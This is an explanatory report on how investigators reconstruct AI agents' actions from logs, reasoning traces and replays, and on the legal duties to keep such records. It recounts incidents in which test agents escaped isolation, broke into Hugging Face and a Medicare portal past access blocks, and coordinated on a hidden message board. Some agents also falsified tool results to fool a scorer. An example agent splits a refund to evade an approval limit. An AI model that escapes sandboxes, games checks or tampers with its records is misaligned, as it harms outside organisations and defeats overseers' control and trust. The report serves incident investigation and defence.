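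Some systems try to stop a model's claims from passing as records. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for every tool call it runs, using a key that the model cannot reach. A program can then immediately detect when the model claims to have looked something up but cites a receipt that does not exist. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) also signs records of tool calls but gives developers no standard way to sign the model's own account of events. Both designs would expose a lookup that the model invented, but the first would not expose one that the harness invented, because the harness signs the receipts.

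### What the agent's stated reasons are worth

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the harness keeps this text, an investigator can learn from it why the agent split the refund, but only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps match the process that produced the action.

In most cases, researchers cannot yet directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so they look for contradictions in its behaviour. They might add a hint to a question and see whether the model changes its answer to fit the hint while giving some other reason. They might also shorten the model's written reasoning, or insert a mistake into it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning.

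The results vary by model and task. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that chains of thought give some insight but often misrepresent the model's internal processes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models designed to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar finding from an earlier comparison of three such models, but notes that that comparison tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. None of this evidence comes from agents that handle money.

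Reasoning can also mislead by leaving things out. *Lie to Me* describes work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an outsider can learn what matters from the written text. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor. The shop's agent might write that the customer had supplied a new card and that $240 was under the limit. Both statements would match the email and the rule, but a reader would not learn that the harness had just refused the same refund when it was requested as a single payment.

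The investigator may not have the original reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and that text was typically 40 characters long, which suggests that the developers' tools had received summaries.

Some researchers study the numbers inside the model as it works instead of the text it produces. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a simple program could read from these numbers whether a task needed a tool, even when the model failed to act accordingly. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that most mismatches between needing a tool and calling one arose because the model's action did not follow its internal judgement. An accurate account of what a model concluded might therefore not explain what it did next.

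The harness's instructions can also influence whether a model calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traced this decision to a specific pattern inside the model. The text that the harness puts around a request made a tool call more likely, and the content of some requests then suppressed it. A model might give only the customer's request as its reason, even though the vendor's instructions also contributed. This is another reason for the shop to keep every version of those instructions.

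These three studies concern whether a model calls a tool, not why it chose a particular amount or card. Their methods also need access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model from a provider does not normally have.

For the shop, the agent's written reasons are therefore most useful as leads. Suppose the reasoning before the first $240 refund says that two smaller payments would avoid the need for approval. An investigator can compare that explanation with the order of events. The harness had just blocked a $480 payment, and the two smaller payments add up to $480. This match makes the explanation much more credible than it would be alone. If the reasoning never mentions the limit, the limit may still have played a part.

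## How investigators reconstruct what agents did

The investigator of the refund starts with several incomplete records: the harness's log, the payment company's log, the model provider's copies, the email, and perhaps the agent's written reasons. Most of these belong to a party with something to lose. The investigator has to save the records, put them in order, and check them against each other.

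### Working back from the payment

Some records are deleted automatically, so the investigator starts with those that will expire first. These are probably the model provider's copies, which the shop doesn't control, followed by the mail company's delivery logs. The shop should pause the agent without restarting it, because a restart may clear unfinished log entries and further runs may overwrite its memory. She copies each record, computes a hash of the copy, notes who took it and when, and works on a duplicate. She also saves the versions of the instructions, tool descriptions and refund rules that were in use that morning.

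Next she builds a timeline. The best starting points are events timed by an outside party, such as the arrival of the email and the two refunds. She fits the harness's entries between them in order of call number. If the harness's clock ran four seconds fast, she moves all its entries four seconds earlier. For each time, she notes whether a machine recorded it or she inferred it.

Then, for each entry, she looks for a matching record in the logs of the systems the agent used. Calls c-04 and c-05 should each match a refund at the payment company, while c-03, which was blocked, should match only the model provider's copy. A missing record is a lead only if she had reason to expect one.

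To find the input that changed the agent's course, she searches for the first appearance of each payment detail. The card ending 9031 first appears in the email. The $240 amount appears in nothing the agent read, so the model generated it, directly after the refusal. The email therefore explains where the money went, and the refusal probably explains why it went in two parts. If she stopped at the email, the shop might improve its mail filtering but leave the gap in its refund rule.

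By now she will have a favourite explanation, and she should write down what the records would contain if a different one were true:

| Explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| The customer asked for the refund | A login to her mailbox from a device she normally uses, and a card in her name |
| A stranger wrote in her name | A forged sender address or an unfamiliar login, and a card in another name |
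| A clerk told the agent to pay the card | The card number in the clerk's instructions |
| The harness sent one refund twice | One $240 call in the provider's copy, but two requests at the payment company |

The provider's copy has two separate $240 calls, which rules out the last explanation. The clerk's instructions don't mention the card, which counts heavily against the third. The first two remain open until the mail company or the card's bank answers.

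The investigator's report should separate what the records contain, what she infers, and what nobody knows. The records contain two payments that the agent made after a refusal. She infers that the agent probably split the amount because of the refusal. Nobody knows who wrote the email.

### Why running the agent again is not enough

If the shop tried to settle the matter by giving its agent the same email again, the result would be hard to interpret. A model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Even with this randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can change a word, and one changed word can lead to a different tool call. The provider may also have replaced the model since the first run, and the order lookup would now return an order with two refunds on it. If the tools were live, the agent might also pay the stranger again.

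To reproduce an agent's run closely, investigators need the full input to every model call, the exact model version and settings, every tool result, and the agent's memory at the start of the run. The harness can then return the stored tool results instead of calling the tools again.

An investigator can use this material in two ways. She can feed the model's stored replies through the same version of the harness to check whether the harness blocks $480 and allows $240. She can also give the model its stored input from just after the refusal a hundred times, count how often it splits the refund, then change one thing and count again. Suppose the model splits the refund in 40 of 100 trials, but in only 2 of 100 when the refusal adds that the limit covers the whole order. The wording of the refusal then clearly affects what this model does. It very likely did in March too, although the trials,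 like attack tests, give only a rate.

Replay also fails once the new run diverges from the old one. If the model looks up the customer's card history this time but didn't before, the shop has no stored answer to return. When several agents react to each other, the runs diverge sooner.

### Four days from disclosure to attribution

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its reconstruction on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published theirs, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

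Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted anomaly detection. The company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, still without knowing whose agents they were. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, so an alert may have waited over the weekend.

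In its *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes how it came to recognise its own agents:

- On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw no connection with Hugging Face.
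- On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation.

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

The shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. OpenAI says only that the credentials made a common cause possible. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, and three independent matches are much harder to explain by coincidence.

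Each company had part of the answer. If Hugging Face's notes already included the server name on 17 July, the companies could have saved three days by comparing lists that day. OpenAI later brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to check its account of what the agents did in both companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Which records existed

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The records came from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used to run code. Hugging Face analysed them with language models it ran itself. According to the security company Elastic, the safety filters of commercial models had blocked the material because it contained attack code. Wijk and colleagues ran into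 similar filters until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access. Anyone who plans to analyse an attack with a commercial model should check beforehand whether its filters will block the evidence.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. One of their two main sources was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. It contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents.

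The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its unedited reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They searched all the transcripts for twelve types of behaviour, one at a time, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages or considering whether to warn a human. For each section of a transcript, the model listed relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the top-rated entries and a random sample, and wrote a summary. The researchers checked selected passages themselves. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these searches.

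OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and told the researchers that its own staff could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the researchers could not rerun anything, so they could not do the kind of trial described above for the refund.

### Measuring what was missing

Wijk and colleagues checked for missing transcripts using a method that would work for many other investigations. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, they should find an action for every message.

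On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face and could trace three to an author. OpenAI repeated the exercise on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. Most of the relevant activity was missing from a set that had looked substantial, so OpenAI collected the rest.

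With the larger set, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to an exact action and another six to a likely author. They conclude that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One untraced message in 100 supports a figure of about 95% or more by itself, so "well over" is slightly too strong. The sample also doesn't cover conversations elsewhere, and the researchers found some agents passing files through other services. The transcripts had gaps, mostly where an agent's machine had reset, so the share of activity on record was lower, a bit over 90%.

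The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened. OpenAI said it could not restore the times soon enough, so the researchers estimated them. Agents sometimes come across the time by accident, for example in a website's reply. The researchers collected these known times and spaced the actions between them evenly. To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where times are easy to estimate. The researchers warn that times near the start or end of a transcript may be off by hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

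Nian and colleagues report a similar finding in *Auditable Agents*. Their controlled experiments show that investigators can still recover part of the information about who was responsible when the usual logs are missing. In either case, investigators need some trace that survived for another reason.

### When the agents edit the record

The agents had read about ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks honestly. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Some found a way to make the record show a false tool result, which the researchers saw in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

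All 96 cases looked like small tests, such as a command that should have printed one word and appeared to print another. The researchers found no agent that had rewritten earlier parts of its own transcript. They admit that more skilful forgeries would be harder to find, but argue that if such forgeries existed, they would expect to see some attempts of middling quality too, and they saw none.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, saying that none of the manipulation attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two reports may be referring to different logs, since Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts and OpenAI may feed its monitors from another source. Neither report resolves the difference, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's before they published.

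Even a harness that accurately logs what it receives can record a tool result that the agent made up, which is another reason to check important results against the systems they supposedly came from.

### What the agents were after

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, though it offered this only as an inference. OpenAI likewise describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

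They had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers, and tag every motive that appeared in the agents' reasoning:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
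| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had no time to check the tags carefully and the two leading motives overlap. An agent that downloads another agent's transcript could be looking for the answer or for hints about the scoring. The tags barely separate these two motives, at 97 and 89 out of 100.

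A more persuasive piece of evidence is that the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as answers. Many were also sure that their tasks could not be solved in the permitted way. Their main concern was that the scorer would reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. An agent in that position has little use for a stolen solution, but it would gain a lot from knowing how the scorer accepts or rejects answers.

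The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so they could have submitted their strings and passed. An investigator who knew how the test worked but could not see the agents' reasoning would have had no reason to suspect this motive. That may also explain Hugging Face's reading, since the commands the agents ran on its machines would look much the same either way. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

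In this case, hundreds of agents wrote compatible reasons for their actions, messaged each other about the same problem, and spent days on projects that make sense only if they believed what they wrote. Their stated reasons can still leave things out, as any model's can.

### What could not be settled

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. The researchers suspect an outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. Nobody can therefore say whether these agents would have achieved their goals.

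The message board is not entirely reliable evidence, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained enough access to edit it. The researchers looked for successful deletions up to 13 July and found none. They consider later deletions unlikely, but had no transcripts from those last days.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would try to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

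OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment apart from the credits, but acknowledge that while editing they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They did their own analysis but relied on OpenAI for every record they saw.

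### Letting a model look for the fault

Wijk and colleagues delegated reading the transcripts to analysis agents because a team of three could not have read them in six days. They report errors that resulted. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model also tended to take the side of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack.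 The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but are not confident that they would have noticed any.

The wording of a search strongly affected what investigators found. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool results. A later search for tampering found the 96 transcripts but missed that the agent that started the message board had also falsified a result. People and models reading single records did no better in the Hearsay tests, where they overlooked many careful alterations.

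*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can find faults automatically, using failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Models then tried to identify both by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it to narrow the search. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

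Later methods are based on what would have happened if a step had been different. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model infer why a step went wrong, imagine a correction and predict the outcome. It found the right step in about 47% of the benchmark's automatically built systems and 29% of its hand-built ones, compared with 17% and 12% for the baseline. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on runs in which its developers had either corrected a step and replayed the rest or planted a fault. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used for these figures, so current accuracy may well be higher.

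For a case like the refund, the definition of a decisive step is a bigger problem than accuracy. Correcting the agent's first attempt to pay an unknown card would have prevented the loss, so that step would count as decisive under the benchmark. The shop also needs to know about the refusal message and the gap in its rule, but neither is an action by an agent. A program that identifies the decisive step less than half the time is still useful for suggesting where to look first, as long as someone then reads that part of the log.

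### Having records and reading them

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before anyone broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared software store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

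Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as missed and not acted on, but only some of them were missed. On 27 June, people read the record and understood a good part of it, but did not judge it urgent. OpenAI adds that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the messages between agents were. More logging would not have helped in either case. Someone needed to connect three events, weeks apart, that different people had handled.

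The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded faster to a similar problem. On 28 July 2026, it noticed what Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* calls "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems. AISI began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

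AISI took three days to notice the agents' activity, but acted quickly once it had. The activity began on 25 July, according to a passage in AISI's technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery, which suggests that its records of the runs were in good order. However, its blog post describes one challenge, run 122 times, while the technical paper mentions two. Anyone who wants to know how often agents misbehave on a given task would need to resolve this discrepancy first.

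Anthropic's case took longer to come out. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest breach was at least three months old when the public heard of it. Delays that long make every later step harder, because logs expire at the affected organisations too, and their staff have had no reason to keep them.

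OpenAI now wants software to read its agents' reasoning and actions as they happen. A serious alert is supposed to reach staff within 30 minutes. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it gave no false alarm rate. If most alerts are false alarms, the people on call will have strong reasons to dismiss the next one quickly.

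## Record-keeping duties, privacy and liability

Accounting rules require the shop to keep a record of the two $240 refunds, but hardly any law requires it to record the $480 attempt that its harness blocked. The European Union has come closest to imposing a general duty to log what an AI system does. Its requirement covers only certain uses and has not yet taken effect.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

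The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, or operator. The logging duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). Others are used for sensitive purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing (Annex III).

Suppose the shop buys a second agent to rank job applicants. This agent is high-risk, its vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Three articles then apply:

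| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to record events that help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and monitor it after sale and in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other system, the provider chooses the fields. The article does not require logs to include a tool call's arguments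 or the rule that allowed the call, or require any way to detect later changes to the log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This reading of the law is rather broad. Lawmakers required the names of human checkers only for biometric identification, which suggests that they meant them to be optional elsewhere. Recording roles, delegation and oversight is still sound advice, since an investigator would need that information.

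Six months is also short for a legal dispute. In England, for example, a customer usually has six years to sue over a broken contract. Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so some will have to keep them for longer. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so they don't oblige a payment company to keep the independent record that could expose a faulty harness.

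The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, delaying the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Some guides are out of date. Claw Times, for example, gives the six-month minimum correctly but still has the old 2026 deadline.

Companies that want more detail can consult ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, which went out to national standards bodies as a draft in 2025. Following the final standard would still be voluntary, and would give a company a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU listed a European version in its Official Journal.

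### Agents that fall outside

Probably none of the three articles covers the shop's mail agent. The high-risk list doesn't include answering customers or paying refunds. It also doesn't include writing code, booking travel or managing files, which many agents do. The vendor still has to design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI, but that duty doesn't require a log.

The Act also excludes people who use an agent for private purposes, systems used only for defence or national security, and most research and testing before a product goes on sale. Even a system on the Annex III list can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date, and does not profile people.

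An agent's status can change with its job. If the shop told its mail agent to rank applicants, the shop could become the provider and have a duty to build the logging. An operator therefore needs to record what it has authorised each agent to do and when that changes.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

A log detailed enough to settle the refund dispute contains the customer's name, orders and emails, and perhaps an illness she mentioned when she returned the goods. Tool results can also contain passwords or access tokens, which an intruder could read in the log and use.

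The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. If the customer asks the shop to erase her data, the shop can refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception would cover the log of a refund she already disputes, but it is a much weaker reason to keep every customer's emails for six years in case one sues.

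The same law can help the customer get evidence, because she can ask the shop for the personal data it holds about her. In a 2023 case involving the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could find out when and why the bank's staff had looked up his data, but generally not the employees' names.

The shop can reduce the personal data in its log in three main ways, each of which costs an investigator something.

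**Redaction** removes or masks data before the harness stores it. The sample refund record, for instance, has only "card ending 9031". This protects the full number if someone steals the log, but it also prevents investigators from recovering the number from the log. If the customer has two cards with the same last four digits, the log does not show which one received the money. Software that strips personal details from emails may also remove part of an injected instruction. If the harness replaces each card number with a consistent label, such as "card A" or "card B", an investigator can still see whether the card in the email is the one that received the refund.

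Storing a hash in place of the content lets an investigator verify a text that someone else still has. If the customer produces the email she sent, the investigator can hash it and compare the result with the log. But if nobody kept the email, the investigator cannot recover it from the hash. The comparison also fails if a mail program has changed a single space, and the hashes don't show how similar the two versions are.

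A plain hash is also poor protection for guessable data. Someone who knows the last four digits of a 16-digit card number has 12 left to find, and because one digit is a check digit that depends on the others, about 100 billion possibilities remain. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second would test them all in under two minutes. Combining the number with a secret key before hashing prevents this, but the investigator then needs the key to check a match.

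If the shop encrypts content under a key it can destroy, as in Agent Flight Recorder, everything stays readable until the shop has to erase it. When each customer's texts have their own key, destroying one customer's key erases that customer's data, even in old backups, and leaves the hash chain intact.

Of the three options, encryption is the most useful to an investigator while the key exists, but once the key is destroyed it is as bad as deletion. It is also awkward to run, because one order lookup may return 40 customers' details. The harness then has to split the result by customer or encrypt it under a single key, and destroying that key makes all 40 customers' details unreadable. Whoever holds the keys can also destroy evidence and make it look like routine deletion, so the shop should record who ordered each deletion and why, and suspend deletion for any run in dispute.

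These methods can be combined. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with stricter access controls. They also suggest recording each time someone exports evidence. The shop could keep amounts, order numbers and rule checks in plain text for years, and the encrypted emails for a much shorter time.

### Whether a company can disown its agent

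In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

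Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, which mattered as evidence. One of the airline's defences relied on its contract terms, but it did not submit them, so the tribunal found that it had not proved that defence.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But it would be odd if a company were liable for what its chatbot wrote and not for money its agent paid out, so the shop probably could not disown the two refunds.

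The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in almost every US state, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. But a person is bound only by messages that are her own act or that come from her own system. To hold the customer to the refund email, the shop has to show that she sent it. If she did not, and the shop owed her a refund, paying a stranger probably has not settled the debt.

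In 2024, the United Nations adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. By default, it attributes an agent's action to the operator, meaning the party that uses the agent. But the other party cannot rely on an action if it knew, or should have known, that the operator could not reasonably have expected that action.

Suppose a buyer hides an instruction in an email and the shop's agent sells her a $900 camera for $9. Under the model law, the shop could probably refuse to deliver. To prove what she knew, the shop would need the email as the agent received it. A log containing only the price and the order number would not include that email.

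### When one side withholds the log

In most of these disputes, the company has the log the customer needs. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses this imbalance for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

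The first presumption covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so it does not help a customer whose vendor never logged blocked calls in its harness. She would then depend on the second presumption, for which she still needs some evidence of her own.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help with the refund. It could apply if an agent deleted a customer's family photographs.

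In the United States, the first issue would be whether the court admits the log. The hearsay rule covers only statements by people, so most courts do not treat an entry that software generates by itself, such as "refund blocked", as hearsay. A manager's typed note that "the customer confirmed by phone" is different, because it is a person's statement and the shop would be using it to prove that the call took place.

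A court might still admit the note as a business record if someone with knowledge wrote it at or near the time and the shop kept such notes routinely. It would be much less likely to admit a report that the shop wrote after the customer complained. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a railway employee's accident report because its main use was in litigation, not in running the railway.

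The shop also has to show that the log is genuine and that its system produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying, and can use a hash to show that a copy matches the original. The certificate only makes the log admissible, so the customer can still argue that it is incomplete.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The judiciary's rule-makers published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would probably not affect a simple log entry such as "refund accepted", but it could well affect an AI model's conclusion about which step in a long run caused the loss. Such models have had low accuracy in tests, which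 would give a court good reason to be careful.

US federal courts are more forgiving than the EU directive about missing records. If the shop deleted its log on a routine schedule before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, it would normally face no penalty. If it deleted the log after the complaint, the court could order measures to repair the harm. But the court would have to find that the shop intended to deprive the customer of the log before it could tell a jury to assume the log was unfavourable.

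### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an agent to research spending on medicines. The agent used an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* entry describes the agent as reportedly bypassing repeated access blocks. OpenAI found that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file, but found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

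The table uses Australian time and follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The break-in happened early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
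| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 4 days |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 days |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had a record of the run but had not found the breach in it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), it found the breach while reviewing training incidents after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Services Australia also had logs, which its staff were using on 18 September to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported. These logs were useful as a second record, but only after OpenAI had told the agency where to look. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that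 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

The next 29 days of delay had a different cause, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach by then. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They wrote to an inbox that the agency kept for security tips from the public and checked once a day.

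The agency then rated the incident low-impact, and a briefing for its minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Both organisations that held records of the breach therefore had some reason to control when the public heard of it. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it in late September.

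Kwon apologised at the hearing and said OpenAI would now notify people even with partial information. The company had since reported another breach to New South Wales within 48 hours, which he credited to real-time monitoring. That is much faster than 83 days, though it is a single case.

Reading old records is also expensive. OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, to review around 50 petabytes of data. The review went back about 11 months, to November 2025. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only the six months that the EU will require of high-risk systems, the review could have gone back only to April. The EU's logging duties would probably not have applied to this agent, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

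In September, Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Fortune reported that Article 55 sets deadlines of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents, but those deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice.

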